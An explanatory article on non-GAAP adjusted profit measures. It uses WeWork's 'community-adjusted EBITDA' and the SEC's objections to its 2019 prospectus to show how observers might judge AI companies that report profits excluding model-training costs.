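# WeWork's "community-adjusted EBITDA" and how to judge AI companies' profits that leave out costs

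## What adjusted profits are and which costs they leave out

In 2017 the office-rental company WeWork lost $933 million under standard US accounting rules. It showed bond investors a profit of $233 million for the same year, using its own measure, "community-adjusted EBITDA".

Both figures came from the same books, but they count different costs. The standard accounting rules are called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. A non-GAAP measure is one that a company defines itself, by adding items to a GAAP figure or removing them. US law allows such measures within limits, and many listed companies publish at least one. Critics now bring up WeWork's measure when somebody describes an AI company as profitable before counting the cost of developing its models. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what kind of cost model development is.

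### From revenue to net income, and back up

Suppose a company runs three gyms. In one year its members pay it $1,000,000, which is its revenue. Rent, instructors' wages and electricity at the gyms come to $700,000. The company bought its treadmills some years ago, and under GAAP it spreads their price over the years it uses them, recording $90,000 a year as depreciation. (Amortization is the same treatment for assets that aren't physical, such as a purchased patent.) Subtracting these direct costs, including depreciation, from revenue leaves a gross profit of $210,000.

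The company also has costs that don't belong to any single gym. It spends $120,000 on marketing and $180,000 on its head office, including $40,000 of stock-based compensation. This is pay in shares or options, which GAAP counts as an expense although it uses no cash. Preparing to open a fourth gym costs $60,000, and settling a lawsuit costs $20,000. Subtracting all these costs from gross profit gives operating income, a loss of $170,000. After $40,000 of interest and $5,000 of taxes, net income, the bottom line, is a loss of $215,000.

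EBITDA means earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. It adds those items back to net income, which for the gym company gives a loss of $80,000. Analysts use it to compare companies that have borrowed different amounts or bought their equipment at different times. The gym company still has many other costs, and it can choose which of them to add back to its earnings when it calculates an adjusted figure. A cost added back in this way is called an add-back.

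| Step | Added back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net income under GAAP | | −$215,000 |
| Interest, taxes and depreciation | $135,000 | −$80,000 (EBITDA) |
| Lawsuit settlement | $20,000 | −$60,000 |
| Stock-based compensation | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| Opening the fourth gym | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Marketing | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| Rest of the head office | $140,000 | $300,000 |

The $300,000 in the last row of the table is the gyms' contribution margin, which is revenue less the costs assigned to a unit such as a building, a product or a customer. The adjustments don't change how much the company earned. If it collected its fees and paid its bills in cash within the year, its bank balance fell by $85,000, before any spending on new equipment.

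### Reasons for add-backs, and the usual objection

Several of these adjustments have a legitimate purpose. Anyone forecasting next year's profit would want to leave out the cost of a lawsuit that is over. A lender checking whether the company can pay its interest this year has reason to leave out depreciation and share-based pay, since neither uses cash.

Contribution margin helps with a different decision, which gyms to keep. Suppose two of them contribute $160,000 and $150,000 and the third loses $10,000. The owner should probably close the third. Closing the $150,000 gym because the company loses money would increase that loss, since the head office would cost about as much as before.

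The same kind of calculation can show whether growth would make the company profitable. The average gym earns $70,000 of gross profit, so five would earn $350,000, just enough to cover the $345,000 the company now spends on marketing, the head office, interest and taxes. A company in that position loses money because it is small, and more gyms would make it profitable. But this works only if the central costs don't rise as the company adds gyms, and only if it can eventually stop paying to open new ones. If members keep leaving and each gym needs its own advertising to replace them, the loss grows with the chain.

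The standard objection to adjusted profits is that they leave out costs that come back every year. A chain that opens a gym each year has opening costs each year. Staff who receive shares would want cash instead if the shares stopped, and issuing those shares leaves existing owners with a smaller slice of the company. Depreciation uses no cash because the company spent the cash earlier, when it bought the treadmills, but it will have to spend more to replace them. Even lawsuits can be a running cost for a company that settles one most years.

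Some adjustments count expected future savings rather than past costs. In lending to riskier companies, where EBITDA often determines how much a business can borrow, the newest adjustment counts savings the borrower expects from AI, according to Accounting Today's *AI future savings is latest EBITDA tweak to jolt debt investors* (2026), which calls EBITDA "a fairly fuzzy number".

### What the regulator allows

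In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate these measures. The SEC adopted two layers of rules the following year in *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*.

The SEC's *PART 244 — REGULATION G* (2003) applies to whatever a public company tells the public, including in press releases and on conference calls. A company that gives a non-GAAP figure must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which is a schedule of the differences between the two, much like the table above. It must not publish a non-GAAP figure that is misleading when read with the text around it.

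Documents filed with the SEC must meet further conditions, which Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)* reproduces in full. The GAAP figure must have equal or greater prominence. Management must explain why it thinks the adjusted figure is useful to investors. A company also may not remove a charge as "non-recurring" if it had a similar one within the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another within the next two. If the gym company settled a different lawsuit last year, it cannot remove this year's settlement as "non-recurring".

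In *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of published questions and answers, the SEC's staff explain how they interpret both sets of rules. The latest update was on December 13, 2022, according to KPMG's 2026 handbook, *Non-GAAP financial measures*. The staff object to giving an adjusted figure more prominence than the GAAP one. Their examples include a headline that gives the adjusted figure and omits the GAAP one, larger type for the adjusted figure, a reconciliation that begins with it, and calling it a "record" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result.

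In their best-known answer, the SEC staff say that a performance measure could mislead if it leaves out "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses necessary to operate a registrant's business". (A registrant is a company subject to the rules.) The staff's shorter text from May 2016 (SEC 2016), which was in force when the agency wrote to WeWork about its 2019 share offering, already contained nearly the same phrase. In 2022 the staff added that they treat an operating expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals.

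Each word in that phrase narrows the costs it covers. Depreciation and stock-based compensation are not cash expenses, so the gym company can add them back without much worry. Marketing and the head office clearly fit the description. The cost of opening the fourth gym is debatable. A company that opened three gyms in ten years and plans no more after the fourth might defend the add-back, but a chain that tells investors it is a growing business would struggle to call the cost of growth abnormal. The staff say they consider a company's strategy and industry when they decide what is normal.

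They also object to "individually tailored" accounting, meaning adjustments that change how GAAP recognizes or measures an item. If a gym member pays $600 in January for a year's membership, GAAP counts $50 of revenue a month. A measure that counted all $600 in January would be tailored. So would one that switched expenses from an accrual basis, where a cost counts in the period it belongs to, to a cash basis, where it counts when the company pays it. Suppose the gym signs a five-year lease at $10,000 a month with the first six months free. It pays $540,000 in all, and GAAP generally spreads that evenly at $9,000 a month, which accountants call the straight-line lease cost. On a cash basis, the gym would report no rent for the first six months.

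The SEC staff reserve the term "EBITDA" for net income before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. A company that adds back anything else must use a different title, such as "Adjusted EBITDA". If it presents either figure as a measure of performance, it must reconcile that figure to net income. The staff also say that some measures would mislead investors even if the company thoroughly described each adjustment.

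Contribution margin fits poorly with this guidance because it leaves out normal, recurring cash expenses by design. In practice, the staff have tolerated it under conditions. According to Deloitte's *3.2 Reconciliation Requirement*, they expect a company to identify the figure as non-GAAP and reconcile it to the most comparable GAAP measure. If that measure is gross margin, the reconciliation should start from "fully loaded" gross margin. For the gyms, this means starting from the $210,000 left after depreciation, not from $300,000.

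All of this guidance is interpretation by SEC staff. It often uses "could" and "may", and how it applies depends on the facts of each company. The staff apply it mostly through letters asking a company to justify or change a measure. EY (2025) found that non-GAAP measures were among the two most frequent topics of these letters in the year to June 2025.

Regulation G applies only to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it. It does not cover a private company that gives an adjusted profit to a journalist or to its existing investors, though the general law against securities fraud still applies. When the company files a prospectus (Form S-1), which it must do before selling shares to the public, Item 10(e) covers that filing.

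In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (January 2026), the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of the whole regulation, which includes Item 10(e). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked him to drop the equal-prominence rule and consider abolishing Item 10(e). Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, also urged the SEC to consider abolition, and both groups argued that the item largely duplicates Regulation G. That is partly true for established public companies, although abolition would remove the equal-prominence rule and the two-year test. It is mostly wrong for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, because Regulation G usually does not apply to it yet. Without Item 10(e), the specific rules on non-GAAP figures would not cover the prospectus in which such a company introduces its preferred measure of profit.

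The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, defended detailed disclosure rules in general, arguing that many companies disclose only what they must or what makes them look good. So far the rules have not changed. In *Securities Alert*, the securities lawyer Jeff Haughey (2026) counted the SEC's proposals up to September 1. None of them covered non-GAAP measures, and he expected the wider amendments to Regulation S-K to come later.

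### The two big costs of an AI company

A company that builds its own AI models spends heavily on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run them. Training cost is the cost of developing a new model before customers use it. Most of it goes to compute for the final training run and the many experiments and failed attempts that precede it. Inference cost is the cost of running the finished model to answer users.

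Companies usually report inference and training costs on different lines of their accounts. Each answer to a paying customer uses some compute, so inference costs rise with sales, much as a factory's materials costs do, and belong in the cost of revenue, above gross profit. Training comes before there is anything to sell, and a given run may never lead to a product, so its cost goes under research and development, below gross profit. Under GAAP, companies generally have to record research and development as an expense when they spend the money, rather than spread it over later years as they would the price of equipment.

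As a result, an AI company can report a large gross profit and a large operating loss at the same time. A company with $100 million of revenue, $40 million of inference costs and $90 million of training costs would have a gross profit of $60 million. Subtracting training turns that into a $30 million loss, before the costs of sales staff and a head office. If the company leaves out training, it can truthfully report that the rest of the business made $60 million.

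An AI company can use the same chips to train a model one week and serve customers the next, so it has to decide how to divide their cost between the two uses. It also has to decide whether inference for people who use a free version counts as a cost of revenue or as marketing.

Two AI companies with identical models and customers could report very different EBITDA if one owns its chips and the other rents the same chips from a cloud provider. The owner records much of its compute cost as depreciation, which EBITDA excludes, while the renter records an operating expense, which lowers EBITDA.

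How the SEC's staff would treat an add-back for training depends on the wording of their 2022 guidance. Training is an operating expense, and mostly a cash expense if the company rents its compute. A developer that releases new models every year could hardly deny that the expense recurs. It could still argue that training is not "necessary to operate" its existing business, because finished models keep earning money after training stops. The strength of that argument depends on how long customers would keep paying for an old model while competitors released better ones.

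## WeWork's 2018 bond sale: from a $933 million loss to a $233 million profit

WeWork started in New York in 2010. It rented offices from landlords, fitted them out with desks, meeting rooms and kitchens, and sublet them to customers it called members. These ranged from freelancers who took one desk for a month to large companies that took whole floors for longer. By early 2018 it had 234 locations with 251,000 desks, according to Bisnow's *An $18B Rent Bill, A $934M Loss, But WeWork's Membership And Occupancy*, and members filled about 81% of the space.

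The main risk in this business was that members could leave within months in a recession, while WeWork's rent would stay the same. Its US leases ran for about 15 years on average, while its memberships lasted less than two, according to its 2019 prospectus. In 2018 it had promised landlords about $18 billion in future rent. Pressman (2018), in *Reviewing the Risks In WeWork's $500 Million Bond Deal*, compared the company to a bank that lends money for years when its depositors can withdraw their money any day.

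The $18 billion somewhat overstates the danger. WeWork leased each building through a separate subsidiary, and Bisnow reported that the parent company's guarantee lasted only 12 months on average for a 15-year lease. In principle, WeWork could give up a bad building at limited cost.

### The bond

WeWork had paid for its growth mostly by selling shares. In August 2017 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank put in $4.4 billion at a $20 billion valuation, according to The Real Deal's *WeWork is selling $500M in junk bonds* (2018). In April 2018 WeWork sold bonds for the first time. It planned to borrow $500 million, received orders for about five times that amount, and raised the sale to $702 million. The bonds ran for seven years at 7.875% interest, or about $55 million a year.

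The bonds were junk, meaning the rating agencies saw a substantial risk of default. S&P rated them B+ and Fitch BB−. Moody's, which WeWork had not paid for a rating, rated them lower. Bloomberg's *Moody's Pulls WeWork Credit Ratings, Citing Lack of Information* described that rating as in the lowest speculative tier.

Simpson Thacher (2018), the law firm for the banks that handled the sale, noted that the bonds were sold under Rule 144A and Regulation S. These SEC rules let companies raise money from large institutions and investors abroad without registering the securities. WeWork was also still private, so the SEC's rules on non-GAAP measures did not cover the offering documents.

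The documents disclosed the $933 million loss. They also gave "three different layers of adjustments", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Going Concern reprinted in *Let's All Have a Good Laugh at WeWork's Stupid 'Community Adjusted Ebitda'* (2018).

### The steps from loss to profit

The table starts with the GAAP loss for 2017. The amounts added back are the differences between the rounded results.

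| Measure | Added back | Result | Main costs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss under GAAP | | −$933 million | |
| EBITDA | $164 million | −$769 million | Depreciation |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $576 million | −$193 million | Stock-based compensation, and rent not yet due |
| Adjusted EBITDA before growth investments | $242 million | $49 million | Marketing and expansion |
| Community-adjusted EBITDA | $184 million | $233 million | Head office |

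In all, WeWork added back $1.17 billion of costs, which is more than its revenue for the year.

Global Finance's *WeWork Works Bond Market Despite Unusual Accounting Practices* gave the EBITDA figure, and *WeBorrow*, a blog post on the sale, listed the three adjusted figures. Readers can check most of the steps against the audited accounts WeWork published in 2019.

Adding $163 million of depreciation and amortization back to WeWork's $932 million operating loss gives EBITDA of −$769 million. Interest, taxes and currency effects nearly cancelled each other out that year.

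The largest step, the $576 million to adjusted EBITDA, had two main parts. The first was stock-based compensation, including payments to consultants, which came to about $297 million in the last three quarters of 2017. The second was the difference between the rent WeWork recorded under GAAP and the lower rent it actually owed for the year. This difference was $162 million at open buildings for the full year and $86 million at unopened ones in the last three quarters. Together these items make up about $545 million. First-quarter amounts and smaller adjustments, such as acquisition costs, probably explain the rest.

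Most of the stock-based compensation in 2017 was unusual. CREtech's *The numbers behind WeWork's growing empire* attributed that year's jump in administrative costs mainly to an October buyback of employees' shares at above fair market value. GAAP treats the excess as pay. Stock-based compensation within administrative costs was $17 million in 2016, $261 million in 2017 and $18 million in 2018. Someone forecasting WeWork's 2018 results therefore had good reason to leave out most of the 2017 amount.

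WeWork then removed what it called growth investments. Pressman wrote that this took out almost all of its sales and marketing costs. The audited accounts list $143 million for sales and marketing and $110 million for "growth and new market development". Their total, minus the roughly $11 million of stock-based compensation already added back, is $242 million, the same as the step in the table. The exact match may be partly luck, since some of the cash costs of preparing new buildings probably belong in this step too.

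The last $184 million that WeWork added back was head-office costs, which left only the results of its buildings. General and administrative expenses were $454 million, or about $187 million without stock-based compensation.

Reports disagree about WeWork's 2017 revenue. The audited figure is $886 million, which also appears in Axios' *Digging into WeWork's new financial metric*, based on the bond documents. CREtech's *Here's how much money WeWork made and lost last year* gave $866 million, crediting The Wall Street Journal, and Pressman gave $822 million. The two lower figures are probably partial totals rather than typing errors. Membership fees made up about 93% of revenue, or $822 million. WeWork calculated its community-adjusted margin from membership and service revenue together, and *Documents Shed Light On The Cash Cost Of WeWork's Major Expansion* (Ali, 2019) reported that margin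 as 26.9% for 2017. A profit of $233 million at that margin implies membership and service revenue of $866 million. The remaining $20 million came from other activities.

### Which rent the measure counted

Community-adjusted EBITDA was a contribution margin, like the $300,000 in the gym example. WeWork calculated it after subtracting the rent, staff, internet and maintenance costs of open buildings, though people sometimes remember it as a profit before rent. Bloomberg News' *WeWork doubled revenue last quarter amid global expansion* (2018) correctly described it as leaving out the costs of expansion and of central operations, such as human resources and legal work.

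But it didn't count all of the rent that GAAP requires. Landlords typically gave WeWork several months free at the start of a lease and raised the rent later, so the straight-line lease cost was higher than the rent due in the early years. WeWork's prospectus lists $347 million in rent due for open buildings in 2017. The straight-line adjustment added $162 million, and contributions from landlords took off $51 million, bringing the total to $459 million.

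WeWork's revenue that year exceeded the GAAP cost of running its open buildings by only $71 million. Adding back the $162 million rent adjustment gives $233 million. (Two smaller differences appear to offset each other: WeWork's formula excluded $20 million of other revenue and probably a similar amount of stock-based compensation for staff at the buildings.) So about 70% of the building-level profit came from the treatment of rent. Most commentators in 2018 discussed the marketing and head-office costs and missed the rent adjustment. It mattered more the following year, when WeWork renamed the measure and the SEC objected to the missing lease cost, as Business Insider's *WeWork convinced a skeptical SEC to let it use a wonky metric* reported.

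WeWork defended its treatment of rent by arguing that a new building is partly empty, so low rent in the first year goes with low revenue, and both rise later. The adjustment also nets to zero over a whole lease, because WeWork eventually has to pay the rent it left out. In 2017 nearly all its leases were in their first half, so most of those payments were still to come.

The choice of rent also affects the claim that a location needed only 60% occupancy to break even, which made WeWork's buildings look safe. If a building's costs are fixed and it breaks even at 60%, then at 81% occupancy it keeps about 26% of its revenue. This is almost exactly the community-adjusted margin, which suggests that WeWork calculated the 60% on the same basis. With straight-line rent, the same rough calculation gives a break-even point near 75%.

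### Arguments for and against

Artie Minson, WeWork's president, defended the measure to Axios (2018) as the best way to show unit economics, meaning how much money a single building makes. WeWork left out company-wide costs because they don't belong to any one building. The article compared this to the hamburger chain Shake Shack, which reports a "shack-level" profit margin for its restaurants. The journalist, Dan Primack, thought the comparison was imperfect and called the measure "still kind of silly, but less silly than it at first appears".

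The comparison is fair in purpose, since investors in any chain want to know whether its branches make money. But "shack-level" clearly refers to the restaurants' profit, while "community-adjusted EBITDA" sounds like the whole company's profit after some unusual adjustment. Matt Levine, a columnist at Bloomberg View, guessed that WeWork was using "community" as a synonym for "building". WeWork would have avoided much of the ridicule with a plainer name, such as "building-level profit".

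Levine defended the measure more fully, with separate reasons for shareholders and lenders. A shareholder in a fast-growing company accepts losses now because the company could later stop expanding and become profitable. Building-level profit helps show whether that would work. A lender gets no share of the growth and cares mostly about the bad case, in which SoftBank stops investing and WeWork cannot expand. The bondholders might then take over the company, cut everything inessential and collect the difference between the rent WeWork receives and the rent it pays. Community-adjusted EBITDA is a rough estimate of that difference.

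He admitted that the estimate was too generous. Even a drastically reduced WeWork would need some executives and would have to spend something on sales to keep its buildings full.

Adam Cohen, the founder of the bond research company Covenant Review, told The Wall Street Journal that he had never seen the phrase "community-adjusted EBITDA" in his life. His objection is weaker than its fame suggests, because new measures were common. In *WeWork Is Banking On Enterprise Clients As It Pays A High Price* (Meunier, 2018), Jonathan Price, a consultant who had financed serviced offices since the 1990s, recalled that WeWork's older rival Regus had introduced a new measure when it first sold shares. Still, a lender cannot easily compare companies on a measure that only one of them uses.

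FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's finance blog, wrote that the measure made WeWork "profitable if you exclude its cost to grow profits". That describes the marketing and expansion add-backs well, but not the last $184 million, because a head office isn't only a cost of growth. The blog also listed employees' cash pay among the exclusions, but the measure did not exclude the pay of staff who ran the buildings. Euromoney's *High-yield bond market* made a similar mistake when it said WeWork ignored all its sales costs.

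Jesse Rosenthal of the credit research company CreditSights objected to both the measure and the business. He told Global Finance that he understood why a young company might want unusual measures, "but they took liberties way beyond what you normally see". His report, "WePass", advised against the bonds mainly because of WeWork's long leases, its cash spending and its lack of experience in a downturn. WeWork would have had those problems even if it had published only its GAAP loss.

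### If WeWork had stopped growing

The defence depends on how many of the excluded costs would have disappeared if WeWork had stopped adding buildings. Some clearly would have, including spending on new markets and, once WeWork had finished the buildings it had already leased, the $131 million a year it spent on buildings before they opened.

The head office would have become smaller, but a company with more than 200 buildings still needs accountants, lawyers and managers. If WeWork had kept the whole head office, its $184 million cost plus $55 million of interest on the new bonds would have come to $239 million, slightly more than the $233 million the buildings earned by WeWork's own measure.

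Marketing is harder to judge. WeWork said it spent heavily only when a building opened. Once a location was about 80% full, sales staff at the building took over, and the measure counted their pay as a cost. Some of the other marketing spending was easy to cut, such as the roughly $26 million spent on events and sideline businesses in the last three quarters of 2017. But memberships lasted less than two years on average, so WeWork would have to renew or replace each one at least seven times during a 15-year lease. It was already using more discounts to attract members, and revenue per member fell by 6.2% in 2017. If WeWork had stopped advertising, it might have needed even larger discounts.

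The following calculation assumes that if WeWork stopped growing, it would still spend half as much on its head office and a quarter as much on marketing. Both fractions are guesses, chosen to be fairly generous to the company.

| 2017 figures, without growth | Rent as due that year | Straight-line rent |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of open buildings | $233 million | $71 million |
| Half of the head office | −$92 million | −$92 million |
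| A quarter of marketing | −$36 million | −$36 million |
| Interest on the new bonds | −$55 million | −$55 million |
| Left over | $50 million | −$112 million |

For a year or two, the company could have paid its lenders. As free-rent periods ended and rents rose, its results would have moved towards those in the right-hand column unless its revenue rose too.

Revenue probably would have risen somewhat, because WeWork opened 86 locations in 2017 and many had not yet filled. WeWork aimed for a building to earn a 30% profit margin over its whole lease, after all rent. On 2017 revenue, that margin would be about $260 million, leaving $77 million after the costs in the table.

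WeWork would also have had to replace worn-out furniture and fittings, an expense that no version of EBITDA includes. Fitting out a desk cost it an average of $5,631 in 2017, after landlords' contributions, according to figures in Petition's *WeWork's Unintentional Comedy*. For 251,000 desks, that is $1.4 billion. If everything lasted for a full 15-year lease, replacement would average $94 million a year, more than the $77 million left over if every building met its target.

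The $244 million in cash that WeWork's operations brought in during 2017 is weak support for its measure. WeWork attributed the increase over 2016 mainly to larger payments from landlords towards fitting out new offices, which it would stop receiving if it stopped opening offices. The construction itself appears under investment in the cash flow statement, where WeWork spent about $1.5 billion that year.

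Levine's bad case also assumes that members keep paying. WeWork would most likely stop growing because of a recession or because its investors lost confidence, and in a recession the rents it collected would fall. A 10% drop in 2017 revenue would have cost it $89 million, turning the $50 million in the table into a loss. Giving up the worst buildings would have helped. But the measure was a poor guide to what lenders could recover in a downturn, because it described buildings that were 81% full in a strong economy.

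### Why investors bought the bonds

It is hard to know how much community-adjusted EBITDA influenced buyers. They could see the GAAP loss, and WeWork warned them that it might never make a profit. Meunier quoted Price's simpler explanation for why they bought, which was that institutions had plenty of money and few high-yield investments. WeWork also held $2 billion in cash, and its shareholders had reason to protect a company they valued at $20 billion. Rosenthal, who disliked the bonds, conceded that SoftBank could keep putting in money and postpone the problems.

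According to Global Finance, the bonds' price fell by 8% in the first two weeks of trading, which cost the first buyers about as much as a year's interest. By May 21 it had recovered to 95% of the original price.

Adjusted profit had one direct effect, which was to limit WeWork's borrowing under the bond contract. WeWork could take on certain new debts only if its "growth-adjusted EBITDA" over the previous four quarters reached a minimum, which was $200 million for borrowing in 2019 and rose in stages to $2 billion from 2022. Because this measure left out growth costs, WeWork could increase its losses by expanding faster and still pass the test, whereas spending more on expansion would have made a test based on ordinary EBITDA harder to pass.

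## WeWork's 2019 stock offering: a new name and the regulator's objections

WeWork kept using the name "community-adjusted EBITDA" for at least a year after the bond sale. Its community-adjusted EBITDA for 2018 was $467.1 million, according to Axios' *WeWork doubled revenue and loss in 2018* (2019). On May 15, 2019, Axios' *WeWork discloses earnings, CEO discloses why it might go public* (2019) reported a figure of $169.5 million for the first quarter. The measure reminded some Wall Street experts of the 1990s technology bubble, according to Business Insider's *WeWork's latest earnings report shows it's still using a controversial accounting method* (2019).

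On August 14, WeWork published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. Axios' *WeWork files for long-awaited IPO* found "zero mention" of community-adjusted EBITDA in it. WeWork now called the measure "contribution margin".

WeWork therefore changed the name publicly between May 15 and August 14, 2019. It may have changed it earlier in private. It had sent the SEC a confidential draft of the prospectus in December 2018, and Business Insider could not obtain the letters WeWork and the SEC exchanged before August.

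### The old measure and a second version

The prospectus gave two versions of contribution margin, which differ only in how they count rent. One uses the straight-line lease cost that GAAP requires. The other, which WeWork called "contribution margin excluding non-cash GAAP straight-line lease cost", uses the rent due in the period.

The version with the long title was community-adjusted EBITDA under a new name.

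| $ million | With GAAP lease cost | Straight-line adjustment | With rent as due | Community-adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 70.8 | 162.3 | 233.1 | 233 |
| 2018 | 199.0 | 268.1 | 467.1 | 467.1 |
| First quarter of 2019 | 67.9 | 102.2 | 170.1 | 169.5 |

The small difference in 2019 probably arises because WeWork recalculated that quarter under a new accounting standard for leases.

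The version with the full lease cost was the useful addition because it let readers see that the treatment of rent accounted for more than half of the profit WeWork had been reporting for its buildings. The new name, "contribution margin", was also more familiar. Accountants have long used the term, and Lyft and Peloton were promoting similar measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Flags Cash-Flow Measure That Made WeWork Look Profitable* (2019).

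### From a $904 million loss to a $142 million profit

The table shows how WeWork got from its GAAP loss for the first half of 2019 to both versions of the measure. Small differences are due to rounding.

| Step | Change, $ million | Result, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss under GAAP | | −904.7 |
| Remove investment gains, interest and taxes | −464.8 | −1,369.5 (operating loss) |
| Remove other businesses | −105.5 | −1,474.9 |
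| Add back depreciation | 255.9 | −1,219.0 |
| Add back the head office | 389.9 | −829.1 |
| Add back growth and new markets | 369.7 | −459.3 |
| Add back sales and marketing | 320.0 | −139.3 |
| Add back costs of unopened buildings | 255.1 | 115.8 |
| Add back stock-based compensation at the buildings | 26.0 | 141.8 (with GAAP lease cost) |
| Add back the straight-line adjustment | 198.1 | 339.9 (with rent as due) |

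The first step makes the loss bigger because it removes a $486 million gain, which WeWork had recorded when the value of its financial agreements with a related party (an insider, such as a major investor) changed. Axios at first described this gain as interest income from an unclear source, but actual interest income was only $34 million. Without the gain, the net loss would have been about $1.39 billion. Because the gain had nothing to do with renting out desks, the operating loss is a better starting point than the net loss for judging WeWork's business that year.

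Some reports, including *WeWork's IPO Filing Reveals Revenue Growth and Cash Burn* (Baker and Huet, 2019), put the loss at $690 million, which is the share that belonged to WeWork's own shareholders. Outside investors owned parts of some of its subsidiaries and bore the other $215 million. Both figures are correct, but the $904 million loss is the one to compare with contribution margin, because contribution margin includes all the revenue and costs of those subsidiaries.

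The $142 million figure counts rent as GAAP requires. The SEC's main dispute with WeWork was over the other version, which came to $340 million.

Both versions shrank as a share of revenue between the first half of 2018 and the first half of 2019. The version that counted rent as it came due fell from 28% to 25%, and the version that used GAAP lease cost fell from about 12% to 10.5%.

### How free rent affects the measure

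Suppose WeWork signs a ten-year lease at $100 a month with the first nine months free. It will pay for 111 months, or $11,100. Under GAAP, WeWork spreads that cost evenly over all 120 months, recording $92.50 a month from the beginning.

WeWork spends the first five months fitting out the building, and members pay from month six. For four months, the building has revenue but owes no rent. Suppose also that members pay $50 a month in total during those four months, while the building fills, and $150 afterwards. Ignoring staff and other running costs, the two versions give these monthly results:

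| Months | Members pay | Rent due | Profit with rent as due | GAAP lease cost | Profit with GAAP lease cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | $50 | $0 | $50 | $92.50 | −$42.50 |
| 10 to 120 | $150 | $100 | $50 | $92.50 | $57.50 |

WeWork had this case in mind when it defended its measure. Counting rent when it is due gives a profit of $50 a month throughout. GAAP shows a loss at first, although the building is performing as WeWork planned.

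But if the building never fills and members keep paying $50, WeWork's version shows a $50 profit in month nine and a $50 loss in month ten, even though the business hasn't changed. The GAAP version shows the same $42.50 loss every month from the day the building opens.

The measure therefore depended on new buildings filling up as planned. WeWork grew from 279 locations to 507 in the year to June 2019. It classed 70% of them as not yet mature, and many of those were still in a free-rent period.

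WeWork was right that the straight-line adjustment nets to zero over a whole lease. But both versions leave out the costs of unopened buildings, and in this example $462.50 of the GAAP lease cost comes before the building opens. Over the full ten years, the GAAP version therefore counts only $10,637.50 of the $11,100 rent, while WeWork's preferred version, which counts rent as it comes due, includes all of it. WeWork's version shows a lower profit over the whole lease, despite showing a much higher one in the early years.

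### The SEC's four objections

On August 30, 2019, the SEC's staff sent WeWork 37 comments on the prospectus. In one of them, the staff wrote that contribution margin "could be misleading", gave four reasons, and asked WeWork to remove the measure from the whole document.

The law firm Skadden (2019) answered most of the SEC's comments on WeWork's behalf on September 3. Another firm, Cravath, Swaine & Moore, answered the ones about contribution margin and rent the next day. John White, who signed Cravath's letter, had once run the SEC division he was writing to, as Business Insider noted when it published the correspondence. He mentioned "various communications and meetings" with the staff over several months, so the argument had begun before the prospectus became public.

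#### Missing lease cost

The staff's main objection was that the version that counted rent as it came due ignored the accounting standard for leases and left out a material part of WeWork's "primary cost of sales". The amount was material. Leases for open buildings cost $836 million under GAAP in the first half of 2019, and this version left out $198 million of that, or nearly a quarter.

Cravath replied that WeWork had hidden nothing, because wherever the prospectus gave the disputed figure, it also gave the size of the adjustment and, at least as prominently, the figure with full lease cost. Cravath also argued that whether a measure misleads in its context is ultimately a legal question that depends on court decisions as well as the views of SEC staff.

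This was a reasonable defence of the prospectus. Bloomberg Law's report, for example, quoted the $142 million rather than the $340 million. But by the same reasoning, a company could publish almost any measure with a long enough explanation.

Cravath understood from conversations with the staff that they were relying on their warning about "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses". That warning fits this adjustment badly, because the $198 million was rent that WeWork did not yet owe. The staff's objection to "individually tailored" accounting is a better argument, because WeWork had replaced GAAP's timing of the cost with its own.

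#### Revenue without rent

The staff also objected that the measure would include revenue from some buildings but no lease cost for them, as in months six to nine of the example. WeWork's free-rent periods averaged nine months, and a building could start earning revenue as early as five months after WeWork took possession.

Cravath called the effect immaterial because it happens only once per building, when few members have moved in. It also gave new figures showing that, counting rent as it came due, buildings that were not yet mature had a margin of 26% in the first half of 2019, compared with 24% for mature ones. Cravath implied that if free rent distorted the measure, the newer buildings would look much better than the older ones.

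The comparison supports WeWork's claim that its measure fairly indicated what a new building would earn once it was full. But a half-empty building should have a much lower margin than a full one, because most of its costs are fixed. If the margins were about equal, low early rent was probably making up the difference, which is close to the staff's concern. Even the mature buildings fell short of the 30% margin that WeWork aimed for over the life of a lease.

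WeWork and the staff also disagreed about whether free rent was becoming less common. Skadden told the staff that WeWork had not seen such a trend as it expanded abroad. The staff replied that the prospectus contradicted this, because WeWork had explained its higher lease costs by citing its expansion into regions where free rent is "less customary". With less free rent, new buildings would make less money in their early months, and WeWork's measure would lose some of its advantage over the GAAP version.

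#### Landlords' contributions

Under GAAP, companies treat a landlord's contributions to fitting out a building as a reduction in lease cost, spread over the lease. SEC staff objected that WeWork had kept this adjustment, which lowered its costs, but removed the spreading that raised them.

In the first half of 2019, landlords' contributions reduced WeWork's lease cost by $69 million. Excluding that reduction as well would have cut the disputed figure from $340 million to $271 million, and the version with GAAP lease cost from $142 million to $72 million.

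Cravath answered this objection well. WeWork received $486 million in cash from landlords in those six months. If it had counted that money when it arrived, as it counted rent when it fell due, contribution margin would have been about $757 million. Cravath argued that leaving the money out altogether would also have been unfair, because landlords who contribute to construction generally charge more rent, and the measure counted that rent. WeWork could have borrowed the money instead and paid less rent, and the loan payments would not have affected the measure.

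Cravath's argument still has a weakness. Contribution margin included the landlord's contributions, which paid for walls, desks and wiring, but left out the depreciation of all of these, so it counted none of the construction cost.

#### No gross profit

WeWork had described contribution margin as a kind of "non-GAAP gross profit" without showing its gross profit under GAAP. The staff wanted the GAAP figure and said it should reflect the cost of preparing buildings before they open and the depreciation of furniture and fittings, which are "an integral part" of what members pay for.

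WeWork would have had good reason to avoid publishing that number. In the first half of 2019, its membership and service revenue exceeded the cost of running open buildings by $116 million. Subtracting the $255 million it spent on unopened buildings leaves a loss of $139 million, before any depreciation.

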